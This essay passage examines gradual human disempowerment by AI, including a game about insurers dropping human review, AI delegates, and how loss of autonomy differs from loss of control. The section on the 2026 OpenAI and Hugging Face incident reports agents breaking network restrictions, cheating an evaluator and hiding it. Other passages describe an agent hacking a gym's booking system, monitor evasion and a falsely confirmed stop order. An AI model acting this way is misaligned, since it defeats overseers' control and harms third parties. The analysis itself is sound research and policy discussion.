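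Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity suggests a further objection, that people have long depended on machines without losing self-government. A month without electricity would be a catastrophe in Belgium, but nobody thinks this dependence means Belgians no longer govern themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against treating dependence as disempowerment, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority.

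This seems right about dependence. But the grid replaced muscles, candles and coal fires, and left in place the engineers, regulators and voters who make decisions about electricity. AI could replace some of those people too. The history of earlier technology can't settle the question, because no earlier technology could supervise itself.

### A game about human review

To illustrate the argument about competition, suppose that two insurers, Alder and Birch, both use an AI system to decide claims, and each must choose whether to keep the staff who review its decisions. If both keep human review, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that insurer cuts its prices and earns 4, while the other loses customers and earns 1. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage and both suffer from uncaught mistakes, so each earns 2. Alder's earnings come first in each cell.

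| | Birch keeps review | Birch drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch keeps review, Alder earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If Birch drops review, Alder earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Alder therefore does better by dropping review whatever Birch does, and Birch can reason the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop review and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it. Explaining this to the managers wouldn't help, since a manager who understands the table still does best by dropping review.

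A binding agreement changes this. Suppose the law fines any insurer that drops review 1.5. Dropping it alone now yields 2.5, which is less than 3, and dropping it alongside the other insurer yields 0.5, which is less than 1, so both keep review. Any fine above 1 has this effect if inspectors catch every offender. If they catch only half, the fine has to exceed 2. An informal promise would not be enough, because breaking it would still yield 4.

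Cheaper review could achieve the same result without a law. If better tools cut the cost of review by 1.5 for anyone who does it, Alder earns 4.5 by keeping review when Birch does, against 4 for dropping it. When Birch drops review, Alder earns 2.5 by keeping it, against 2 for dropping it. A saving of only 0.5 would not change the outcome, because dropping review would still earn more in both cases. Engineers who reduce the cost of oversight may therefore see no effect until the reduction is large.

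The insurers might also keep review on their own if they expect to compete for years. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. An insurer that drops it first gains 1 that year but loses 1 in every later year, because each then earns 2 instead of 3. Keeping review is therefore worthwhile if the chance of competing for another year is at least one half. This would be much harder with four hundred insurers, because none could easily tell which others had dropped review or punish them for it.

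Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies a game of the same form, with payoffs ranked in the same order, to people who use AI. They can check its output where that matters, or accept it unchecked and get more done. In one possible outcome, which Hila calls "delegation lock-in", careful users start accepting output unchecked because they fall behind those who already do.

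Hila's model also allows for better outcomes. In one, a lasting minority of users keeps checking answers, either to understand them or out of distrust. In another, employers and other institutions set rules that change the payoffs. Hila also thinks it matters how people learn about each other's habits. People who merely notice their colleagues delegating may feel pushed to follow, but those who openly discuss what use is acceptable take on obligations to one another. The model is a theoretical sketch, so it can't show how common any of these outcomes is.

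The main dispute is over the payoffs. Companies can lose out by being careless as well as by being cautious. Uber gave up developing self-driving cars after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street. Their more cautious rival Waymo is still in business. An insurer faces no dilemma if dropping review costs it more in lawsuits and lost trust than it saves in wages.

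This works best where mistakes are visible and customers can leave. A crash makes the news, but a wrongly refused benefit may look the same as a correctly refused one, and the applicant can't apply to another ministry. As AI systems improve, human reviewers will also catch fewer errors for the same wages, so dropping them will become more tempting.

The game also assumes that both insurers prefer a world with review. If both would earn 3.5 without it because policyholders bear the consequences of mistakes, the insurers have no dilemma and will never propose an agreement. The pressure to keep review would then have to come from policyholders, courts or the state.

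### Votes, shares and AI representatives

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that no longer needs its people with rentier states, which live off oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. A state that can fund itself without its citizens' cooperation has less reason to bargain with them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, applies the same comparison to governments that would draw most of their revenue from AI. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries. They are better evidence that a state can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say in how it governs.

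But Norway also has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the state gets its money. Norway is an imperfect test, because it still taxes its workers and needs them in its hospitals, schools and army.

*Position* urges governments to pass the proposed tax before they lose the incentive to look after their people. The revenue could replace lost wages, but it would also make the state depend on AI for income, which is the situation the comparison with oil warns about. People would need some protection besides the money, such as a constitutional right to a share of it.

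Voting may well still give people influence when their labour is no longer needed. Most pensioners don't work, but governments in rich democracies are very attentive to them because they vote. This is probably the best everyday evidence against the claim that institutions serve only the people they need.

However, pensioners live among workers, many of whom have elderly parents and hope to grow old themselves. The people who count the votes and carry out the result are also citizens with something to lose. No state has yet existed in which everyone is in the pensioners' position and machines do the administrative work. The example shows that a vote can protect people without economic leverage, at least while others around them still have some.

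Ownership might protect people too. If citizens own the companies that own the machines, they receive the profits and can appoint the directors. A national fund could spread the shares widely. Without something like it, people who own no shares would receive none of the profits. But ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it, and a state that no longer needed the owners could tax their shares away.

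Shares also protect people's income better than they protect their control. An heiress who owns a chemicals company but has never understood chemistry might collect her dividends and sign what the managers put in front of her. If those managers were AI systems far more capable than she was, and every rival firm was run the same way, she could replace them only with similar systems. Kulveit and colleagues allow for such a future, in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks. They also describe a worse one in which people can no longer secure even what they need to live.

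A more hopeful answer is that well-aligned AI systems, which would reliably do what people wanted, could speak for people who no longer had the time or skill to speak for themselves. Each citizen might have an AI delegate that read every bill and argued for her interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing such delegates. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes simulations in which artificial delegates stood in for absent voters. The outcomes matched those of full turnout, influence was more equal, and minorities got their way more regularly.

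A model can specify what each voter wants, but real citizens often work out their views of a new tax by arguing about it. If a delegate does the arguing, they may never form a view for it to represent. Good alignment makes it possible for AI to represent everyone, but somebody still has to arrange for it to do so. An insurer's AI system that follows its instructions perfectly will serve the insurer, so the managers in the game would face the same temptation to drop review.

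Even then, people may disagree about whether such a government would be legitimate. In a slide presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence, and names hasty adoption and a runaway bureaucracy as dangers. Someone who thinks competence is enough could welcome excellent AI delegates, while someone who values procedures would want people to take part themselves, even if the laws came out slightly worse.

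### Spillovers and resistance

When people have lost power in one part of society, they have often used their strength in another to recover it. Factory workers with little power over their employers won the vote, then used it to get pensions and safety laws. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could weaken all of these sources of power at once. A company with huge profits and few employees could pay for lobbying that loosens the rules on automation. People who depended on AI for news and companionship might find the change natural, or might not hear about it.

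Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out that people notice what is happening to them and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which sought rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were.

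Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, while the United States has mostly left AI companies alone. These differences make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. Upheaval might also come early, because people react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will soon make workers useless could cause a political crisis long before workers become useless. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

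The criticism is fair and makes a smooth, unopposed decline hard to believe, but it does less to show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the British government used soldiers to suppress it. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios couldn't make new shows without them. Strikes work by withholding labour that somebody needs, so they are among the defences that would weaken as AI took over the work.

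Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that governments could use AI to contain a revolt, which would remove the old risk that soldiers might refuse to fire. If so, resistance has its best chance while employers and armies still need people. Jedlička's point about early upheaval then matters a great deal, because the public would be far better placed if it objected ten years too soon than ten years too late.

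Differences between countries might not last either. A country that kept people in charge could fall behind its rivals in wealth or military strength, and would face the insurers' choice on a larger scale. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the experts put racing between AI developers or states among the five most severe risks. But a rich country can tolerate some inefficiency, and many countries already accept lower output in return for longer holidays.

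### The tipping point in *When Autonomy Breaks*

Most of these objections try to show that institutions would still serve people's interests. Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people could lose their autonomy even if institutions did so. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence that always acts in humanity's best interests, but threatens people's autonomy because it makes decisions so much better than they do.

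The argument rests on four assumptions:

- People have free will and autonomy, and no reward can adequately compensate them for losing it.
- AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
- People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves becomes "illogical" because it only brings worse results.
- Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will come to prefer them and resist human decision-making.

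The tipping point comes when relying on human judgement no longer makes sense. People then gradually lose skills such as critical thinking and caring for others, which makes their decisions even worse.

Krook uses the example of a self-driving car. In one analysis of insurance data, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, so there is a serious case for giving up driving. But a car built to prevent all harm might refuse to take its passenger to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Even if the refusal were sensible, she would no longer be deciding which risks to take for a friend.

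Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run the affairs of someone it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years, and her father controlled her money and daily schedule while she performed around the world. Her case shows how long it can take to recover control after losing it. The parallel is loose, because a judge imposed the arrangement on Spears and she objected to it, whereas Krook describes humanity drifting into an arrangement it might like.

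The assumptions also conflict with each other. If nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, it is logical for a person to keep making her own decisions, however much better the machine would do. The most likely defense is that nobody ever faces the whole choice, just as the diner only ever agreed to one more convenience. But then the problem is how small choices add up, and the argument no longer includes the claim that keeping control is illogical.

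*Gradual Disempowerment* and *When Autonomy Breaks* describe dangers that need different remedies. Spreading ownership or building honest AI delegates would help against the danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that institutions neglect people. Neither would address Krook's worry in *When Autonomy Breaks*, which applies even to a country that AI planners run well and whose citizens are not neglected. These measures might even hasten the tipping point by making delegation more attractive.

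### Whether people could take control back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the worst outcome, permanent disempowerment, as humans losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation with no realistic means of restoring it. This could happen even if humans remained numerous and prosperous. The paper scores influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). A low score at one moment would not prove that the loss was permanent, since a country could score 0.1 for twenty years and then recover.

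Several things could prevent a recovery. The people who knew how to do the work might have died, and a country that went back to human officials could suffer years of late pensions and bad harvest plans while it trained them. Short-sighted politics could also keep the old skills from coming back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) names this as one route to disempowerment. A government that looks only as far as the next election would see the drawbacks of retraining officials but not the benefits, so it might keep putting the work off until recovery never happened, even though nothing forbade it.

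Other kinds of lock-in have proved less permanent than they looked. Jedlička mentions railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which is very costly to change once a country has built its network. Yet in 1886 railways across the American South changed the gauge on thousands of miles of track in about two days. They had planned the change for months, every company wanted trains that could run on its neighbours' lines, and they had enough workers who knew how to move a rail. A society trying to take back control from AI might lack all of these advantages.

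Hila likewise treats delegation lock-in as stable only for a time. If nobody checks the output, errors spread until good and bad work look alike, and users may then have a reason to start checking again. This correction depends on AI systems making enough mistakes to be worth catching, so it weakens as they improve.

The claim that the loss would be irreversible is the least well supported part of the argument. People have regained power after centuries without it, and no historical case shows a loss that could never end. But those who regained it could usually fight, strike or do work that their rulers needed, and the argument is based on the assumption that people would no longer have these abilities. Even a loss that ended after two hundred years would be terrible for everyone who lived through it, whether or not it counted as "existential".

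### What would count for or against the argument

The argument is about what institutions do once they need people less, so useful evidence would come from comparing places where that need has fallen by different amounts. Rising use of AI would be weak evidence for the argument, because people could use AI heavily and govern themselves better as a result. Lay-offs would also be weak evidence.

| Where to look | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
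|---|---|---|
| Public money | Governments that come to live off AI revenue respond less to voters | They respond as much as before |
| Competition | Firms with serious human review keep losing to firms without it | Customers, courts or insurers make carelessness cost more than it saves |
| Elections | A new government cannot change what automated offices decide | It changes the criteria, and the decisions follow |
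| Resistance | Groups win less as employers stop needing them | Groups with no economic leverage still win protection |
| Reversal | Offices that withdraw an AI system cannot resume the work | They recover within weeks at a bearable cost |

None of these would be easy to interpret, because a government might ignore its voters for reasons unrelated to AI, and researchers would have to study many countries over many years to separate the causes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded authority, and notes that the idea still lacks a formal framework. It repeats three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing useful assistance from harmful displacement, finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious danger, and measuring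 which remedies work.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure for one person who relies on an AI adviser. In simplified notation, it is

disempowerment at time *t* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(with advice at time *t*)].

*V*(alone) is what she could have achieved at the start with no adviser. The other term is what she can be expected to achieve from time *t*, given how she now behaves. If these were 10 and 7, she would have lost 3. A helpful adviser could make the loss negative. Both terms use her original goals as the standard, so the measure covers a woman who still wants the same things but has become less able to get them, and leaves out any change in what she wants. Extending it to a country would be even harder, because its citizens never agreed on one set of goals.

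The 2026 models show what would follow from their assumptions, but they are not evidence that any government has begun to neglect its people because of AI. Whether reliance on AI can be reversed is probably the easiest part of the argument to test now. A benefits ministry could switch off its AI system for a month, keep it ready to restart in case of trouble, and see how many applicants got their money on time. Failure would be strong evidence that the ministry depends on the system, but success would show less about the whole country, because one ministry can borrow experienced staff from the others for a month and they could not all do so at once.

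## How loss of autonomy differs from loss of control over AI

Control over AI means that a system does what people tell it to do. People can keep that control and still lose autonomy, which is the ability to set their own goals and act on them. For example, a ministry that can switch off its AI system for a month controls the system in one obvious sense. If applicants then go unpaid, the problem lies with the ministry, which cannot pay them without the system.

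The two losses are easy to confuse, partly because experts don't agree on what "loss of control" means.

### Definitions and degrees of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. An agent that can move money or rent computing power has far more opportunity than a chatbot that answers questions about parcels.

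*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control more broadly. According to the UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief uses the term when people have no reliable way to steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts autonomously. This definition doesn't mention how hard it would be to regain control, so it could include an agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon until someone unplugged the server. The definition used by Bengio and colleagues would not. Bengio helped to lead both projects, so the difference probably comes from their purposes. The safety report concentrates on particularly severe scenarios, while the brief examines an incident that people had already stopped.

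Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed many definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some require an AI system more intelligent than humans, and others only a sufficiently capable one. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has strayed from its intended flight path, which a pilot can often correct.

They propose instead to describe degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

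Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* gives a small example of a Deviation. An Australian man reportedly asked an AI agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and it hacked the gym's booking system, which he had not wanted, and cancelled another customer's place.

These degrees are of little use for measuring loss of autonomy. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on their scales using economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. A society run well by benevolent AI planners would suffer hardly any economic damage, so it would score close to zero even if its citizens decided very little. Stix and colleagues explicitly exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. That is reasonable for a guide to preparing for emergencies, but it means a low score is not evidence that people still govern themselves.

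### When a system resists and when people stop looking

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or evading oversight. A single person might cause this by instructing a sufficiently capable system to resist all interference and ignore any later requests. The more common worry is misalignment, a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers and users.

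In passive loss of control, people stop exercising proper oversight, even if no AI system resists it. A House of Lords Library briefing, written for a British parliamentary debate in January 2026, summarises the reasons. An AI system's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to follow. People may also trust automated decisions too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

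Passive loss of control and surrender of autonomy can occur together, as in the benefits ministry, but either can occur without the other. A driver who doesn't supervise the software that picks her route still goes where she wants to go. Conversely, an official who formally oversees a system might read every file and understand every recommendation, but leave the decisions to the system because years of working beside it have convinced him that his own judgement is worthless.

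It is also unclear whether passive loss of control meets the stricter definitions. The ministry's system will stop if the minister orders it to, but thousands of people will then go without money. Whether the minister is able to stop it depends on whether "able" takes those consequences into account. Someone with a large mortgage may likewise say that she can't leave her job, although nobody would prevent her from resigning. The phrase "extremely costly" in the definition by Bengio and colleagues seems to allow for this kind of dependence. But their definition also requires that the system be outside anyone's control, and the ministry's supplier can still change the software at any time.

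The 2026 safety report deals with the difficulty by limiting its section on loss of control to the active kind. A footnote refers readers to the section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of scenarios similar to passive loss. The 2025 edition noted that passive scenarios had received particularly little study.

### AI autonomy and human autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes building agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because they could override human control. It argues that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

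People can lose autonomy without machines gaining much of it. The benefits ministry's system has almost no autonomy, since it only recommends and nothing happens until an official signs. A ban on autonomous agents would therefore change nothing at the ministry. Limiting AI autonomy is a fairly direct way to keep control over a system, but it protects human autonomy only if people use the control they keep.

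### Four cases

Since people can keep or lose control and autonomy separately, there are four combinations.

| | People still govern their own affairs | People no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| **People can direct and stop the AI** | A librarian with an ordering agent | A widower with a companion chatbot |
| **People cannot direct or stop the AI** | A baker in a world with runaway agents | A planned society whose planners stop obeying |

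A librarian lets an AI agent order books for a town library. She sets the budget, reads the list every month and removes any books she doesn't want. When the agent bought forty copies of the same thriller, she switched it off for the spring and ordered the books herself. She delegates much of the work but has kept both control and autonomy.

The widower's chatbot is just as obedient. He can delete it and its maker can retune it at any time. It keeps him talking, as its maker intended, so nobody has lost control of it under either definition. But he doesn't know that it is steering him, and he rarely sees the friends who might have told him. A test of whether the chatbot accepts shutdown would not detect this problem.

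People can lose control of AI without losing their autonomy. Suppose a group of AI agents has spread to rented servers in a dozen countries and nobody can remove them. The agents earn enough online to pay for the servers and otherwise leave people alone. This is loss of control even in the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues, but a baker in Lyon still chooses what to bake and how to vote. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* similarly notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

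The baker's situation might not last. The agents could start to compete with people for electricity, or a government might take drastic measures to remove them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response for different levels of severity, and the most extreme includes shutting down power and other critical infrastructure. Such a shutdown could take away more of her choices than the agents had.

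The planned society might lose both autonomy and control. In its fortieth year, the citizens vote to end one of the planners' housing schemes, but the planners continue it. The citizens can't make the planners stop, and couldn't house anyone without them. The citizens lost their autonomy long before this vote, but nobody can tell when they lost control, because for decades nobody had given the planners an order they might refuse.

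### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, loss of control occurred in real systems, not just in laboratory studies. According to the UN panel's brief, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies and on an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

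In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents couldn't yet operate on their own long enough to cause a loss of control, and that the worrying behaviours appeared in rudimentary form in laboratory tests. By September, Bengio thought that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system.

The panel's main finding is that stopping the agents does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable ones. The immediate lesson, in its view, is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel explaining that this is harder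 to fix than an ordinary mistake, because improving a system usually reduces errors caused by ignorance but may make it better at pursuing a misaligned goal.

The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

Experts disagree about how significant the incident was. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that people shouldn't treat every such incident as "rogue AI". He doesn't think the science-fiction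 scenario of a machine beyond all human control has happened, and he points out that AI companies benefit from hype about what their systems can do.

Both could be right about July, since an attempt can resemble the early stages of a takeover without being one. Whether what happened was a loss of control depends on the definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it that in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. It also meets the UN panel's definition, at least while the staff could not reliably constrain the agents. It does not meet the definition by Bengio and colleagues, because the companies regained control without ruinous cost.

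The incident is strong evidence that safeguards can fail against capable agents, but it reveals very little about human autonomy. Nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face had delegated to the agents the decision to break into another company. When people discovered what was happening, they exercised their agency by recognising that it was contrary to their aims and stopping it.

The incident would be more relevant to autonomy if staff had missed the warning signs because they had grown used to trusting automated systems. Weak monitoring may have played a part. According to the Hindustan Times, the breach of Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. But haste or poor security planning could explain such a delay equally well. Similarly, perfect behaviour by the agents all summer would not have been evidence that their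 users were still making their own decisions.

### How each loss can cause the other

Control over AI depends on people as well as machines. The House of Lords Library describes a method under study at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour and humans audit what it flags. This works only if the auditors can tell a harmless shortcut from a dangerous one, and they may lose that ability if they spend years approving whatever the monitor recommends. The UN panel expects agents to become harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity, so auditing would require more skill while auditors who defer to the monitor get less practice.

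People may also lose the will to restrain a system. Bengio and colleagues suggest that some people who become strongly attached to AI systems might try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. The widower might sign a petition against shutting down his chatbot, or help it get around a limit on how long it can talk to him. It is very uncertain how many people would do this, and far fewer would be able to free a powerful system.

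Dependence on AI also weakens control by making a shutdown more harmful. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know that the harm will be manageable, and therefore recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies in advance. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military AI in Eurasia Review, applies the same idea to a single operation. It argues that defence programmes should have to demonstrate, under stress, that people can withdraw an AI system's authority and that operators can keep essential functions going without it.

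Loss of control can also reduce autonomy. The Pilates customer who lost her place had made a choice and acted on it, but somebody else's agent cancelled the result. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* imagines a larger case, in which an officer orders a military logistics system to stop redirecting shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The officer still has her own goals and sound judgement, but she has lost agency because her decisions no longer determine where the shipments go. The false confirmation keeps her from noticing. If an agent deceives people about more important matters, it may also damage their ability to plan.

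A frightening failure can make people take back decisions they had neglected. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that, in the weeks before its publication in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for slower development of powerful AI. Some people were sceptical of their sudden agreement. Still, a break-in seems more likely to provoke such a call than a ministry whose officials have quietly stopped reading files.

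### One risk or two

According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, people can lose their effective ability to direct or contain a system either because the machine resists or because they give up oversight.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) redefine control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is very close to the definition of human autonomy. By their account, people care about control over AI mainly because they want control over other things, such as the food supply, and they can lose that control without any AI system gaining it.

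They list four requirements for being in control, and these help to show what has gone wrong in each case:

- People must be able to set goals and change them. The citizens of the planned society have stopped doing this.
- They need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The ministry's officials no longer look at the files, so the cycle fails at the start.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The ministry's staffing levels leave too little time to correct mistakes.
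- The parts of a system must have goals that are sufficiently aligned with its overall purpose. OpenAI's agents did not.

The best argument for treating loss of autonomy and loss of control as a single risk is that a misaligned agent and a tired official can break the same process at different points. A single category would also cover institutions that nobody can steer any more. These may get little attention if specialists in loss of control leave out disempowerment and specialists in autonomy mainly study individual users.

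The framework works less well for the widower, who sets goals and achieves them every evening. Chin and colleagues do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure to set goals, but applying that here would require someone to judge that talking to a chatbot is unproductive. The real objection is that the chatbot's maker has steered him without his knowledge. That is a problem of authenticity, which is easy to overlook when autonomy is described in terms of control.

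The reasons for treating the two risks separately are mostly practical. Researchers study loss of control by testing AI systems, and they study loss of autonomy by testing people. If both kinds of evidence count towards one risk, a dramatic break-in may raise estimates of how much judgement people have lost, even though it isn't evidence of that. Good results from shutdown tests could also reassure a government that its officials still make decisions. According to UN News (2026), the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* separates the subjects, covering security and the reliability of AI systems under different headings from autonomy.

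The remedies differ too. Gruetzemacher classes overdependence as "accidental" loss of control, together with fast-moving failures among many interacting agents, and recommends circuit breakers for both. These are automatic interventions like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls too fast. A circuit breaker suits a group of agents that is rapidly using up a power supply, because disconnecting them ends the problem. But disconnecting the benefits ministry from its AI would create a problem, because the ministry would then need experienced staff and time to read files, which a circuit breaker can't supply.

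Emergency planning has a similar limitation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Governments can plan how to detect and contain such an event, but the ministry's decline has no obvious start, so there would be no clear moment to activate a plan.

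The definition of loss of control also determines who has to act. California's SB 53, as Stix and colleagues note, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI models should identify, respond to and report. If the term covered every office that relied too heavily on AI, developers would have to report on workplaces they never see, and serious incidents could get lost among many trivial ones. Limiting it to systems that escape or resist seems more sensible for a duty on developers, but then somebody else has to take responsibility for a ministry that relies too heavily on AI. In Britain, the House of Lords Library explains both active and passive loss of control, but most of the measures it lists, such as research on alignment and plans for containing escaped systems, would do little about the passive kind.

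Separate policies for the two risks therefore seem better than a single one, provided that both cover human oversight of AI. A developer can test whether its agent stops when ordered to, but only the ministry using the agent can find out whether anyone there would know when to give that order, and how long the office could then manage without it.

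## Abuse of AI and concentration of control

An AI system can obey its operators perfectly and still harm other people, if the operators are criminals or answer to nobody.

### Tests for abuse and for concentration

Abuse of AI has to be deliberate, so an investigator must find a person who directed the system and a harmful purpose. There must also be a victim with a fair complaint. Without this last condition, police who use AI to trace a gang's bank accounts would count as abusers, since they harm the gang on purpose.

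Purpose is often the hardest part to establish. The company that made the widower's chatbot probably never wanted him to lose his friends. But if its managers learned that users were losing friends and hid this to protect sales, they would be deceiving customers, and the case would look much more like abuse.

Concentration of control is easier to quantify. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and one firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US regulators classify a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

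The index is a reasonable start, but it measures market shares, and control also depends on what customers could do if they fell out with their supplier. A village's only bakery has a monopoly on fresh bread, but residents can buy flour and bake their own. So it also matters how long customers would need to switch, and whether a court or regulator can overrule the supplier.

Each of the following cases contains one of the risks without the other two.

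An eleven-person fraud ring in a rented flat uses a free model to write messages in Swahili that seem to come from a mobile-money service, a kind of scam that the United Nations panel says existing safeguards may not fit. This case involves only abuse of AI. The ring has no more power over AI systems than any other user, and the victims lose money because the ring lied to them, without having handed any decision to AI.

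In the second case, one company makes models so much better than anybody else's that every business in the country buys them. It won its customers fairly, charges a reasonable price and obeys the law. The customers check the models' work and reject much of it. Nobody is abusing AI, and the customers still run their own affairs, but control is concentrated in one company.

In the third case, twelve companies of equal size offer honest AI assistants, which gives a concentration index of only about 830. Customers can move their data between companies in an afternoon. The public asks these assistants whom to vote for, which job to take and whether to get married, and follows the answers without thinking about them. People have surrendered their autonomy even though the market is competitive by a regulator's standards.

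Twelve suppliers may also offer less variety than customers would expect. The UN panel warns that training on consolidated data sets can produce systems that favour dominant languages and perspectives, so the twelve assistants might give much the same advice. If all of them ran on one company's model, control would still be concentrated in that company, though customers would not see this.

### Domination without interference

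The lawful monopoly's customers have not yet lost anything, and they are as free as before if freedom means that nobody interferes with what a person does. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that this account of freedom is incomplete.

Pettit's best-known example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never whips the slave or gives him an unwelcome order, so nobody interferes with him. But the master could start at any moment without asking anyone, and the slave lives as he likes only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, which he defines as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that another party is in a position to make. Interference is "arbitrary" when nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. Mill makes much the same complaint about the good despot,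 who can take back the liberties he grants.

Suppose a newspaper uses a monopoly AI company's models to translate reports, check facts and sell advertising, and could not publish for a month without them. An editor with a critical story about the company might delay it, shorten it and finally drop it, even though the company has never complained about an article and nobody has interfered with her. On Pettit's view, even a fearless editor who prints the story is dominated, because the paper's survival is up to the company.

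A monopoly doesn't always dominate its customers. An electricity company may be the only supplier in a region, but if the law requires it to serve everyone at a regulated price, and courts enforce that law quickly, it has little discretion over them. It would dominate them if it could disconnect anyone who criticized it.

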